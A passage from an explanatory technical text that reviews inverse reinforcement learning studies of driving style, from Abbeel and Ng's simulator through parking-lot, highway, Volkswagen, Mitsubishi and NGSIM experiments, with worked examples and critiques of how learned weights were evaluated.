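Abbeel and Ng judged that the program had reproduced the style in all five cases. The table shows how much of each demonstration the driver spent in collision, followed by six of the weights behind the policy they chose.

| Style | Time in collision | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
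|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane nice | 0% | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0% | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

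Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, although their theory doesn't guarantee this. Since they stated each driving style in advance, we can compare the weights with what the driver was trying to do. The nice driver's weights match her style. Collisions have the largest of the six weights, and the others fall in the stated order: right lane, middle lane, left lane, off the road. But the weights for the middle and left lanes differ by only 0.0001, so anyone who didn't know the style would conclude that she had no preference between them.

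The middle-lane driver ignored other cars, so her weight for collisions should have been zero. It came out at +0.0094, which is only about 1% of her weight for the middle lane, but the positive sign wrongly implies that she slightly liked collisions.

Suppose the driver in the invented example wants only to be in the right lane and ignores other cars. The program again starts with a policy of driving off the road, where it hits nothing. She spends more time than that policy does both in the right lane and in collisions, so the program gives the right lane a weight of 1 and collisions a weight of 0.1. Her own driving is the best policy under those weights, so the loop stops without correcting the weight on collisions. The weights reflect how she differs from the policies tried so far, including differences she doesn't care about. Something similar probably produced the +0.0094.

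The right-lane nasty driver and the middle-lane driver each spent 72 of 1,200 samples in collision. The right-lane driver's collision weight is the largest of her six. She had to come back onto the road to hit anyone, whereas the middle-lane driver's crashes followed from where she was already driving. So the method did more than count crashes, and it was right to give the two drivers very different collision weights, even though one of the weights has the wrong sign.

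Some other entries seem to have no basis in the style. The middle-lane driver never entered the left or right lane and declared no opinion of either, yet her weight against the right lane is nearly twice her weight against the left. This makes no difference while the middle lane is open, but if roadworks closed it, these weights would favour leaving the road over using either of the other lanes.

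The nine weights missing from the table all concern the distance to the nearest car when there is no collision. Without them, the published results don't show how much room the nice driver wanted.

The match in behaviour was uneven too. The nice driver and the program both spent 60% of their time in the right lane. The nasty driver spent 47% of her time in the middle lane and 47% in the right, while the program spent 32% in the middle and 58% in the right. The program was in collision 13.3% of the time, compared with 11.7% for her, so it did better than she did by her declared standard.

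A program that matches a driver's totals will normally reproduce her faults. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the 2004 guarantee keeps the program's performance close to the driver's even when she drives badly. They built a similar simulator with three possible speeds, in which the demonstration came from a driver who went as fast as possible and ignored collisions. She and the matching program each had 1.1 collisions a second.

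Syed and Schapire's method does better because someone tells it beforehand which features are good and which are bad. It then looks for a policy that does at least as well as the driver under every set of weights with those signs. In their test, it kept the high speed and cut the collisions to 0.5 a second. Next they gave it a demonstration by a driver who went as slowly as possible and tried to hit cars and leave the road. It drove at medium speed with no collisions, as it did when it had no demonstration.

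That is a sensible way to treat a terrible driver, but it would be a poor way to learn about someone who likes driving slowly, because the method relies on the assumption that faster is better. When a feature's sign is uncertain, Syed and Schapire suggest entering the feature twice, once as it is and once negated. If every feature is entered twice, their method goes back to mimicking the driver.

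### Nineteen thousand demonstrations, or one

The program doesn't know the driver's true totals and has to estimate them from what it sees. Two minutes might be unrepresentative, with unusually light traffic or an unusually long spell in one lane. Abbeel and Ng worked out how many trajectories would be enough to guard against this:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

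Here k is the number of features and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The largest possible total for a feature is 1/(1 − γ), so ε(1 − γ) is the permitted error as a share of that maximum. With 15 features, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the first factor is 3,000 and the logarithm is 6.4, so the formula gives about 19,000 trajectories. At two minutes each, that is nearly 27 days of continuous driving, whereas Abbeel and Ng used one trajectory.

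The proof explains why the number is so large. It reserves half the permitted error for the loop and leaves the other half for the estimates. For 15 features together to stay within that half, each one has to be accurate to about 1.3% of its maximum. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of m trajectories misses by more than τ to

$$2e^{-2\tau^2 m}$$

The proof adds up this chance over all the features and asks how large m must be for the sum to fall to 5%.

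Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any driver, even one who drives completely differently on each trip. The middle-lane driver, however, was in the middle lane for all 1,200 of her samples. If she always drives like that, one trip gives her lane totals exactly and the other 19,000 add nothing. The formula also counts each trajectory as one observation, however long it is. But on a highway where cars keep appearing at random, two minutes of driving include many separate encounters with traffic, and the average over them may already be fairly stable.

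So 19,000 demonstrations are enough for the guarantee, but one may still work. The theorem limits how much reward the program loses. In the driving experiment, nobody had written down a true reward, so Abbeel and Ng couldn't calculate that loss and could report only that the driving looked right. They had also chosen driving styles that would be hard to confuse after two minutes, which made the test much easier than one with two ordinary careful drivers.

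Another experiment by Abbeel and Ng, in which they did know the reward, is better evidence that the formula is pessimistic. They used a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features, for which the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories at the same error and failure rate. The program came close to the expert's performance with only a few. Programs that copied the expert's moves needed far more trajectories or never came close. The comparison favours IRL somewhat, because its program was given the rules for how moves worked on the grid, including that 30% of them failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The expert was also a computer that played perfectly.

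Syed and Schapire later derived a formula that requires about 11,500 trajectories in the 15-feature case, and they believed it also applied to the 2004 method. It replaces the factor k with 9, so it lowers the requirement only when there are more than nine features. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022), the original formula gives the smaller numbers. On a set of small grid worlds, it still required 64,963 demonstrations to guarantee a loss no more than half that of acting at random, and 1,624,056 to guarantee no more than a tenth.

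Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such formulas "too loose to be useful in practice." Their method uses the noisy-choice model to measure how well each possible reward function explains the driver's individual decisions, then estimates how badly a policy would do under the plausible ones. On their grid worlds, Syed and Schapire's formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to give the guarantee that this method gave after one.

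Brown and Niekum also found that comparing totals can fail when there is only one short demonstration. They recorded 100 steps of safe driving in which the car changed lanes at random, and used them to rank three policies by how much worse than the demonstrator each might be. One policy avoided all collisions but preferred the right lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. Comparing totals ranked the safe policy last, behind the one that tried to crash, because collisions took up so little of the time that the difference in lanes outweighed them. Looking at individual decisions gave the right order, because a last-moment swerve away from a collision is good evidence that the driver wants to avoid one, even if the swerve is brief.

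This requires an assumption about how reliable the driver is. Brown and Niekum simulated experts who acted at random a fifth of the time. When the program treated them as nearly perfect, its upper limit on the loss was often lower than the true loss. People make mistakes even when they know the objective. Trinh and colleagues asked 11 people to demonstrate driving in a simple simulator, under a reward that the participants had either been given or designed themselves. On average, 8% of the demonstrations weren't the best possible under that reward. The program still met its criterion for having enough demonstrations after receiving them from about a quarter of the possible situations, and the participants rated the resulting driving 4.15 out of 5 on average.

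Researchers are still studying how many demonstrations this kind of learning needs. In the 2004 formula, halving the permitted error quadruples the number of demonstrations. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) shows that the number only has to double if the learner can give two or more answers and only the best one counts. An engineer choosing among 30 learned policies has a similar advantage, but a car in traffic doesn't, because it gets only one attempt.

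### Five drives in a parking lot

In *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (2008), Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues, including Ng, applied the method to a real robotic car. The car already had a program that planned paths by minimising a cost, and they wanted to balance the parts of that cost without adjusting them by hand.

The cost function had seven terms: the distance driven forward, the distance driven in reverse, the number of switches between the two, the distance driven off the road, the distance from the nearest lane, the angle to that lane, and the curvature of the path. van Laarhoven (2009) gives the formulas in a summary also called *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation*. The angle term is the squared sine of twice the angle between the car and the lane. It is zero when the car is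 parallel to the lane or at right angles to it, and highest at 45 degrees, so it discourages cutting diagonally across the lot. The curvature term encourages smooth paths. It measures how far three neighbouring points on the path are from being evenly spaced on a straight line, and doubling the radius of a bend cuts it to about a quarter at each point.

This smoothness concerns only the shape of the path. A path has the same curvature at 5 km/h as at 15, and none of the seven costs involves speed, jerk or the distance to another car. Two drivers who followed the same line at different speeds would therefore get identical weights.

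People drove a car fitted with sensors in three styles. In the "nice" style they kept to the lanes as much as possible, in the "sloppy" style they could leave the lanes, and in the third they could also drive in reverse. The program had five example drives in each style.

As in 2004, the program matched totals, but here they were the totals of the seven costs. It didn't try to match the paths point by point because, as van Laarhoven explains, there may be two equally good ways around an obstacle. The planned paths were similar to the human ones in all three styles.

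Very different weights could have produced the same paths. Suppose that in a parking lot each metre driven forward adds 1 point to a route's penalty. The route along the lanes is 60 metres, and a shortcut is 45 metres, of which 20 are over grass. The shortcut saves 15 points of distance, so the planner will stay on the road as long as each metre off it adds more than 0.75 points. Off-road weights of 1 and 20 therefore give the same path. The exact off-road weight matters even less once the lane weight is included, since a car in the middle of the grass is also far from its lane and gets a separate penalty for that.

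In a larger lot, the same 20 metres of grass might save 100 metres of driving. Ignoring the lane cost, the planner would then leave the road if the off-road weight were below 5, so a car with a weight of 1 would drive over the grass and a car with a weight of 20 would go around. If someone went around in the larger lot in one of five drives, the weight would have to be above 5. Without that drive, any weight above 0.75 would fit the other four, so weights learned from so few drives can depend heavily on which drives are used.

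Van Laarhoven's main complaint is that there was no good way to measure the quality of the planned paths beyond their resemblance to the human ones. Van Laarhoven also thought the problem very small, with seven costs and five examples of each style, and expected trouble from adding many variations of the same cost, such as the square or the logarithm of a distance. The program might then fit the few examples too closely. The weights would probably also become harder to interpret, since several costs would measure nearly the same thing and a small change in the drives could shift weight from one to another.

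## Eight minutes of highway driving per person

None of the seven costs in the parking lot involved speed, so the learned weights couldn't show whether a driver was in a hurry or wanted a smooth ride. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) studied both preferences in *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration*. Each driver spent about eight minutes in a real car on a US highway, demonstrating how they accelerate and change lanes. The researchers hoped that the owner of a self-driving car could show it how she likes to drive, so that no engineer would have to adjust the weights for her.

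### Why smoothness needs a continuous path

Jerk is the third derivative of position, and calculating it from recorded positions magnifies small errors. If a sensor records the car's position ten times a second and one reading is a centimetre off, the jerk computed from that reading and its neighbours will be wrong by 10 to 30 m/s³. Gentle braking has a jerk of only about 1 m/s³, much smaller than the error.

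Kuderer and colleagues therefore describe a trajectory as a chain of smooth curves called *quintic splines*. Over each stretch of time, the car's position in one direction is a polynomial with powers of time up to the fifth:

$$x(t) = a_0 + a_1t + a_2t^2 + a_3t^3 + a_4t^4 + a_5t^5$$

A second polynomial gives the car's position in the other direction. Six coefficients are just enough to fix the position, speed and acceleration at both ends of the stretch. If each stretch starts with the values the last one ended with, the acceleration never jumps and the jerk stays finite. A computer can get the acceleration and jerk at any moment by differentiating, and it can improve a trajectory by adjusting a short list of numbers.

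Each feature adds something up over the whole manoeuvre. In a simple form, with r for the car's position and v for its speed, five of them are:

| Feature | Formula |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | $\int \lVert\ddot r(t)\rVert^2\,dt$ |
| Jerk | $\int \lVert\dddot r(t)\rVert^2\,dt$ |
| Departure from the desired speed | $\int (v_{\text{desired}} - v(t))^2\,dt$ |
| Closeness to other cars | $\sum_{\text{cars}} \int \frac{1}{\text{distance}(t)^2}\,dt$ |
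| Following too closely | $\int \max(0,\ \text{desired gap} - \text{gap}(t))\,dt$ |

The last feature drops to zero once the gap is large enough. If the desired gap is 40 metres, the feature is zero whether a driver stays 50 or 80 metres back. Another feature penalises distance from the centre of the desired lane.

Speeding up more quickly increases total squared jerk much more than total squared acceleration. Suppose a driver joins a highway at 20 m/s and speeds up to 30 m/s, easing the acceleration in and out. If she takes T seconds, her total squared acceleration is 120/T and her total squared jerk is 1,200/T³. Taking ten seconds instead of five halves the first, from 24 to 12, and cuts the second to an eighth, from 9.6 to 1.2.

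### The maximum-entropy loop

Like Abbeel and Ng, Kuderer and colleagues look for weights that make the planned driving match the driver's feature averages. The trouble with matching averages is that many probability distributions over trajectories have the same ones. A driver whose squared acceleration averages 12 might produce 12 every time, or 4 half the time and 20 the other half. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed taking the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive its form for continuous trajectories:

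$$p(r) = \frac{e^{-w \cdot f(r)}}{Z}$$

Here f(r) is the list of features of trajectory r, w is the list of weights in a cost function, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same noisy-choice model as before, derived from a different argument.

Fitting the model is simple in principle. The derivative of the log-likelihood of the recorded driving with respect to a feature's weight is the model's average for that feature minus the driver's average. When the model accelerates harder than the driver, the weight on acceleration should rise.

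The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the method as finding a distribution over reward functions. That's a little misleading, because the distribution is over trajectories. The method returns one set of weights, with no indication of which other weights would have fit the data nearly as well.

Kuderer and colleagues' version of the loop goes as follows:

1. Compute the features of every recorded manoeuvre and average them.
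2. Choose some starting weights.
3. For each recorded manoeuvre, put the simulated car in the same starting position with the same traffic, and find the trajectory with the lowest cost under the current weights.
4. Average the features of these planned trajectories and compare them with the driver's.
5. Raise the weight of any feature that the planned trajectories have too much of, and lower the weight of any they have too little of.
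6. Go back to step 3 until the weights settle.

In this example, the driver who joined the highway takes ten seconds, which gives a squared acceleration of 12. To keep the arithmetic short, the cost function has only two terms: departure from the desired speed, with a weight fixed at 1, and squared acceleration, with an unknown weight. The planner keeps the shape of the speed curve fixed and varies only its duration. In each round, the unknown weight changes by twice the mismatch.

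| Round | Weight on acceleration | Planned time | Planned squared acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.7 s | 21.1 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 9.5 s | 12.6 |
| 3 | 29.4 | 9.7 s | 12.3 |
| Eventually | 31.0 | 10 s | 12 |

The first planned trajectory is much too brisk, so the weight nearly triples, and after that it creeps towards 31.

### One best trajectory in place of an average

Step 3 contains a shortcut. The log-likelihood requires the average features of *all* possible trajectories, weighted by probability. There are infinitely many smooth paths down a highway, and Kuderer and colleagues had no practical way to average over them, so they used the features of the single best trajectory, as if it had all the probability.

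This amounts to assuming that the driver minimises the cost, apart from errors that cancel out. Errors in smoothness don't cancel out, because squaring makes them all positive. Suppose the driver's foot trembles once a second as she speeds up, changing her acceleration by up to 0.3 m/s² either way. Her speed stays within 0.2 km/h of the smooth curve, and her total squared acceleration rises only from 12 to about 12.5, but her total squared jerk rises from 1.2 to about 19. The best trajectory never includes a tremble, because a tremble achieves nothing. On this speed curve, the planner could therefore match a total squared jerk of 19 only by speeding up in about four seconds. In a real fit, speeding up that fast would worsen the match on other features, and the weight on jerk would probably come out too low, as if the driver didn't mind a rough ride.

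In a study of pedestrians that Burgard also co-wrote, Kretzschmar and colleagues report that the same shortcut underestimates feature values when people walk imperfectly. The resulting models assign too much probability to unlikely ways around an obstacle.

The shortcut also loses information about how consistent the driver is. In the full model, larger weights mean a more consistent driver, but the shortcut uses only the best trajectory, which doesn't change when every weight is doubled. Taken literally, the shortcut also allows the constant reward again. No driver can score higher than the best trajectory, so unless she matches it perfectly, the best fit sets every weight to zero, which gives all trajectories the same score. Fixing one weight, as in the example above, prevents this.

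Wu and colleagues compared the shortcut with averaging over sampled trajectories, using recordings from a roundabout. On 33 drives held back for testing, the predicted paths were off by an average of 0.29 metres with the shortcut and 0.21 metres with sampling. That difference is small for many purposes, but sampling also gave the real drive a higher probability in all 33 cases. Sampling took 6 minutes of computation, while the shortcut took 1,800 minutes because it has to solve a new planning problem for every recording in every round.

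### What carried over to new manoeuvres

In the highway experiment, the weights settled after about 30 rounds. Kuderer and colleagues then compared two users whose acceleration and jerk differed, and planned manoeuvres for each that they had kept out of the training data. The planned manoeuvres showed the same difference between the two users. This is decent evidence that a few minutes of driving can reveal how abruptly someone likes to speed up or change lanes, but it comes from only two people, and the new manoeuvres were of the same kinds as the old ones.

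Kuderer and colleagues took the desired speed and lane from the end of each recorded manoeuvre instead of learning them. If a driver accelerated to 120 km/h, they used that as her desired speed for the manoeuvre, and the learning loop inferred only how she preferred to reach it. The weight on speed therefore measures how impatient a driver is to reach a given speed. The objective doesn't include a taste for going fast, so a person who always drives at the limit and a person who always exceeds it by 20 km/h could get identical weights.

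They also selected the manoeuvres by hand, and a small change in where a clip is cut can change the weights. Suppose someone ends the clip of the driver joining the highway after seven of her ten seconds. By then she has gained 7.8 m/s, so the calculation uses a desired speed that is 2.2 m/s too low, and she seems to have reached it in good time. Matching her squared acceleration in the shortened clip gives a weight of about 17 instead of 31, so she would appear to mind acceleration about half as much as she does.

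Kuderer and colleagues acknowledge that no weighted sum of their features fits the demonstrations exactly, so the loop settles on a compromise. This isn't surprising, since real drivers get distracted and make corrections. They also didn't test whether passengers found the result comfortable. Later experiments with passengers examined a separate question, whether people like being driven in their own style.

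### Learned weights against an expert's

Engineers still set weights by hand. *StyleVLA* (2026) describes a dataset of driving in comfortable, sporty, safe and other styles. A planning program generated the data using weights that people had tuned to make the styles distinct. The main alternative is to learn the weights from a driver, which *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls the most direct way to personalise a planner. The question is whether learned weights are better than hand-tuned ones.

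Rosbach, James and colleagues tested this at Volkswagen in *Driving with Style* (2019), using recordings from a prototype car. Their planner uses one reward function for everything from lane keeping to emergency stops. In each planning cycle, it tries many accelerations and steering angles and produces about 4,000 candidate trajectories. The program can give each candidate a probability and average over all of them, so it avoids the shortcut. The human's own path is usually not among the candidates, so the closest ones stand in for it.

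The reward function had 12 features. Seven concerned motion, including deviation from a target speed, acceleration, jerk and a penalty for creeping when the car should stop. The other five included distance from curbs and from the centre of the lane. Rosbach and colleagues switched off recognition of other road users, so the study does not cover clearance from other cars.

An expert had tuned one set of weights for driving in general. Rosbach and colleagues learned separate weights for straight and curvy roads, starting once from the expert's weights and once from random ones. The table shows how much each measure of disagreement with the human driver fell.

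| Measure | Straight road | Curvy road |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in expected reward between the candidates and the human drive | 63% | 67% |
| Average distance of the candidates from the human drive | 44% | 54% |
| Distance of the best trajectory, starting from random weights | 73% | 43% |
| Distance of the best trajectory, starting from the expert's weights | 22% | 4% |

The first row is the hardest to interpret because it measures the gap using the reward function itself, so it depends partly on the overall size of the weights. *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving* (Rosbach, 2024) discusses this problem. The second row is affected too, because larger weights put more of the probability on the highest-scoring candidates. The last two rows avoid the problem by measuring only the best trajectory. The third row shows that the program can learn from a very poor start, though random weights are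 easy to beat. All the distances combine errors in position and heading, and give less importance to the later part of the plan.

The last row is therefore the real comparison with the expert. The 22% improvement on straight roads is worthwhile, but the 4% improvement on curves is close to a tie. The distance also varied less between planning cycles after learning, which is another advantage. But each learned set of weights only had to work on one kind of road, while the expert's single set had to work on all of them. An expert who had tuned a separate set for curves might well have done better there than learning did. The strongest argument for learning may be that it saves labour, since Rosbach and colleagues could produce several specialised sets without anyone tuning them. People still had to choose the features and decide how much to discount later moments.

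Morales and Ferreri made a simpler comparison with their indoor vehicles, testing the learned weights against equal weights instead of an expert's. On the samples used for fitting, the learned weights gave the driver's actual choice a typical probability of about 3.5%, compared with 2.3% for equal weights and 0.8% for picking at random. Most of the improvement over chance therefore came from using sensible features rather than from learning their weights.

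In the thesis, Rosbach thinks Kuderer and colleagues' method suits highways but is hard to extend to more complicated roads. It needs features that change smoothly with the trajectory, and these are difficult to write for a junction full of curbs and markings. Rosbach also argues that a single weighted sum doesn't work well across varied situations. In a follow-up study in central Hamburg, Rosbach's team trained a neural network on 15 minutes of driving to choose new weights in every planning cycle. The network did about as well as separate sets of weights trained for each type of situation, although constant weights worked best for following a lane.

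This makes it harder to say what the weights mean. If the weight on jerk drops whenever the car turns at traffic lights, the driver may care less about comfort there, or the features may leave out something about junctions that she cares about. The network would predict her driving equally well in either case.

### Learning how much a driver will tolerate

*Inverse Learning for Human-Adaptive Motion Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2019), a study at Mitsubishi Electric, handles human inconsistency differently. It assumes that a driver only approximately meets four requirements: staying in the middle of the lane, holding the target speed, keeping accelerations comfortable and keeping a safe distance. The method learns a bell-shaped (Gaussian) probability distribution of the deviations she tolerates. A small variance works much like a large weight, because it makes even a small deviation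 improbable. The distribution also shows how deviations are related, for example whether a driver gives up speed to keep the ride comfortable.

Four people drove a simulated oval track using a gaming steering wheel, for 15 minutes alone and 15 minutes among slow cars. They were told to aim for 50 km/h. Driver 3 had professional test-driving training. The table shows three of the estimates. Drivers start reacting to traffic at a distance that grows with speed, and the safety time sets how much it grows.

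| Driver | High sideways acceleration | Minimum distance | Safety time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 m/s² | 7.3 m | 4.10 s |
| 2 | 1.49 m/s² | 13.6 m | 7.00 s |
| 3 | 7.28 m/s² | 5.9 m | 3.84 s |
| 4 | 2.84 m/s² | 8.5 m | 5.87 s |

By these figures, Driver 2 travelling at 50 km/h reacts to a car about 111 metres away, and Driver 3 to one about 59 metres away. The first two columns are closer to measurements than to inferred preferences, since they come from the middle of each driver's most extreme values. The variances show the trade-offs. Driver 3's variance for speed was about 1, compared with more than 10 for every other driver, so Driver 3 was much less willing to depart from the target speed.

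Planners trained on each person's driving reproduced the differences between drivers fairly well. At 50 km/h, the bends would have produced a sideways acceleration of 3.6 m/s². Driver 2's planner slowed to about 25 km/h, as Driver 2 had, which kept the acceleration to 1.0 m/s². Driver 2 may have slowed down because steering was difficult or out of a habit formed in real cars, rather than for comfort, since someone at a simulator with a gaming wheel presumably feels no sideways push.

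Menner and colleagues also ran the planners on circular tracks that nobody had driven. All of the planners slowed down as the circles got tighter. On a circle with a 25-metre radius, Driver 2's planner averaged 5.2 m/s and Driver 3's averaged 12.8 m/s. Both speeds are plausible for those drivers, but we can't tell whether they are right without human laps on the same circles.

*Inverse Learning for Data-driven Calibration of Model-based Statistical Path Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, added a fifth driver and started each planner from values common to all five. Driver 3's planner took the bend at 36 km/h before any personal training, 41 km/h after 5 minutes of data, 48 km/h after 10 and 49 km/h after 30. About ten minutes seems to be enough, but Driver 3's style might have been clear sooner. The speeds partly reflect how quickly the estimates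 moved away from the common values, which Menner and colleagues had deliberately slowed. After five minutes, some of the estimates were still half the common value and half the driver's own.

Their method doesn't require anyone to cut the recording into manoeuvres, which removes one of the human decisions in the highway study. It still had to be given a target speed, this time from the instructions, and that affected how they interpreted the fifth driver, who never reached 50 km/h on the straights and wandered from the centre of the lane. Menner and colleagues treated both as faults that the planner should not copy, and kept only the gentle cornering. The wandering probably was a fault, but the driver could just as well have wanted to drive below the target speed on the straights.

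## Recorded traffic and the objectives of strangers

Nearly all the drivers in these experiments knew that someone was recording them, and many had instructions about how to drive. A camera on a roof avoids both problems because it records people making ordinary trips. The Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) programme made such recordings by filming American highways from nearby buildings.

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) used 15 minutes of NGSIM data from US Highway 101, starting at 7:50 in the morning. The data give the positions of nearly 3,000 vehicles ten times a second along about 640 metres of road, with five main lanes and a sixth between an on-ramp and an off-ramp. They include very little driving from any one person, because each car crossed the area in about 50 to 70 seconds and nothing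 links it to the same driver on another day.

Those times imply average speeds of only 33 to 46 km/h. The traffic was evidently heavy, so the drivers had little choice of speed and the recordings show little about how fast they wanted to go. The positions also don't show why drivers moved as they did. A driver who moves to the right, for example, may be overtaking or preparing for an exit further on.

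### Thirty ways to spend five seconds

Huang and colleagues assume that a driver thinks of several plans for the next few seconds, predicts how each would turn out, and picks one according to the noisy-choice model. To supply the plans that the driver turned down, their program takes 11 final speeds for each five-second clip, from 5 m/s below the car's current speed to 5 m/s above it. It combines each speed with staying in the lane, moving one lane left or moving one lane right, which gives up to 33 smooth trajectories from the car's actual position. The program then sums over these candidates, usually about 30, instead of over all possible trajectories. Kuderer and colleagues had replaced that full sum with the single best trajectory.

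The reward has seven weights to learn, in four groups.

| What the driver may care about | Features, added up over the five seconds |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Speed |
| Comfort | Size of the forward acceleration, the sideways acceleration and the forward jerk |
| Risk aversion | $e^{-h}$ for the car in front and again for the car behind, where h is the time headway in seconds |
| Effect on others | Total braking that the manoeuvre forces on other cars |

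The risk feature is 0.37 at a headway of one second, 0.14 at two and 0.02 at four. An eighth feature records collisions. Huang and colleagues fixed its weight at −10 because this gave more accurate predictions than learning it. They also divided every feature by its largest value in the data so that units don't affect the weights.

The program includes a small penalty on large weights to stop it fitting a few clips too closely. If a feature was the same in every candidate, perhaps because there was no car behind, only the penalty affects its weight, which shrinks towards zero. The driver then appears not to care about that risk, even though it never came up.

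The treatment of smoothness also loses information. Real driving is full of small, jerky movements that the candidate trajectories lack, so Huang and colleagues replaced each real trajectory with a smooth curve that has the same start and end conditions. This keeps a driver's unsteady foot from distorting the weight on jerk. But two drivers whose clips start and end alike get the same comfort features, even if one braked hard in between.

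The number of candidates of each kind also affects the weights the program infers. For a driver in a middle lane, 22 of the 33 candidates are lane changes. With every weight at zero, the noisy-choice model would therefore predict a lane change in two out of three five-second intervals, and hardly anyone changes lanes that often. To predict that a driver will usually stay in the lane, the program has to penalise something that lane changes involve, such as sideways acceleration. Part of the driver's apparent dislike of sideways acceleration could therefore come from the large share of lane changes among the candidates.

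Wu and colleagues address a version of this problem in their roundabout study by sorting the candidates into bins with similar features and resampling them until each bin holds roughly the same number. For cars driving alone, the resampling made the real drive more probable in all 33 test cases and cut the average error of the predicted paths from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. In merging traffic, the real drives also became more probable, but the predicted paths were slightly less accurate.

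### One reward each, or one for everyone

Huang and colleagues fitted a separate reward to each of 100 drivers, half of whom changed lanes. Most drivers gave a lot of weight to risk from the cars in front and behind, and they differed more in how much they weighted the other features.

One driver's reward put speed above comfort and gave a high weight to not making other people brake. Keeping up speed in the same lane would have brought this driver too close to the car in front, and moving left would have slowed someone behind. The program gave a move to the right a probability of nearly 75%, and the driver moved right. Another driver's reward gave comfort the highest weight. Moving left would have been quicker, but the program gave an 88% probability to staying in the lane. Both explanations are plausible, although the second driver might also have stayed in the lane because of an exit,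 which none of the features would capture.

To test the rewards, Huang and colleagues took 50 five-second clips of each driver, trained on 35 chosen at random and tested on the other 15. They also fitted one shared reward to 150 clips from 20 vehicles. They measured accuracy by "human likeness", which is the distance in metres between the driver's real position after five seconds and the nearest end point of the program's three most probable trajectories. Despite the name, a lower score is better.

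| Model | Personal reward, training | Personal reward, test | Shared reward, training | Shared reward, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.57 m | 2.07 m | 2.23 m | 2.68 m |
| Other cars don't react | 1.53 m | 2.15 m | 2.16 m | 3.17 m |
| No feature for the effect on others | 1.71 m | 2.20 m | 2.47 m | 3.41 m |

In the same test, a standard set of rules for following and changing lanes had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant velocity gave 4.99 metres. Each method produces only one trajectory, so neither had the advantage of three attempts.

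The personal rewards clearly did better than the shared one in this test, by about 0.6 metres. For comparison, candidates whose final speeds differ by 1 m/s end up 2.5 metres apart. On the training clips, the personal rewards gave the real trajectory a typical probability of roughly 13%, compared with 9% for the shared reward and about 3% for picking at random. As with Morales and Ferreri's indoor vehicles, much of the improvement over chance did not require getting the weights exactly right.

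The bigger problem is that the test clips were not really new. Fifty five-second clips make 250 seconds, but each driver was in view for only about 60, so the clips must overlap. If they start at even intervals, each shares almost four of its five seconds with the next. With a random split, about nine in ten test clips would then have an immediate neighbour in the training set. Although seven weights are too few to memorise a path, they can adapt to a particular minute of traffic. If a driver spends the whole minute boxed in behind a truck, weights that fit most of that minute will probably fit the rest. The shared reward had much less of this advantage, because it came from only 20 vehicles.

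Training on the first 40 seconds and testing on the last ten or so would have been a harder test. Even that wouldn't show whether the weights describe the same driver the next morning, which is what a carmaker would want to know. The experiment is good evidence that drivers behaved differently from one another during the minute the cameras recorded, but much weaker evidence that the differences were lasting preferences.

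### How the other cars would have reacted

Scoring a manoeuvre that a driver rejected requires guessing how everyone else would have responded, because the recording only contains their response to what she did instead. If she had pulled out in front of someone, that person would probably have braked, but a simulated car that follows its recorded path will drive into her.

Huang and colleagues let the other cars follow their recorded paths until one of them gets too close behind the driver's car. A standard formula called the intelligent driver model then slows that car down, along with any cars behind it that need to slow. When they switched these reactions off, the error fell slightly on the training clips but rose on the test clips, by 4% for the personal rewards and 18% for the shared one.

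Their explanation is that fixed paths make some possible manoeuvres look like crashes. Suppose a driver stays behind a slow car when she could have merged into a gap the next driver would have opened for her. If the program models that driver's reaction, her choice is evidence that she dislikes changing lanes or making people brake. If it treats his path as fixed, the merge ends in a collision. Avoiding the collision is then enough to explain why she stayed put, so the program learns little from her choice.

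The replay also gives the program the other cars' future paths, which no driver has. In a further test, Huang and colleagues made the program forecast those paths instead. The error of the personal rewards rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres, while that of the shared reward rose only from 2.68 to 2.72, so the personal rewards lost about a third of their advantage. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the risk features, which have high weights for most drivers and depend on where the other cars will be.

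Two years later, members of the same group replaced the simple reaction rules with a neural network. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained the network to predict how surrounding traffic would respond to each candidate plan. On recordings of city driving, this network gave better predictions and more human-like plans than one whose forecasts did not depend on the car's plan.

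### Room for the car behind

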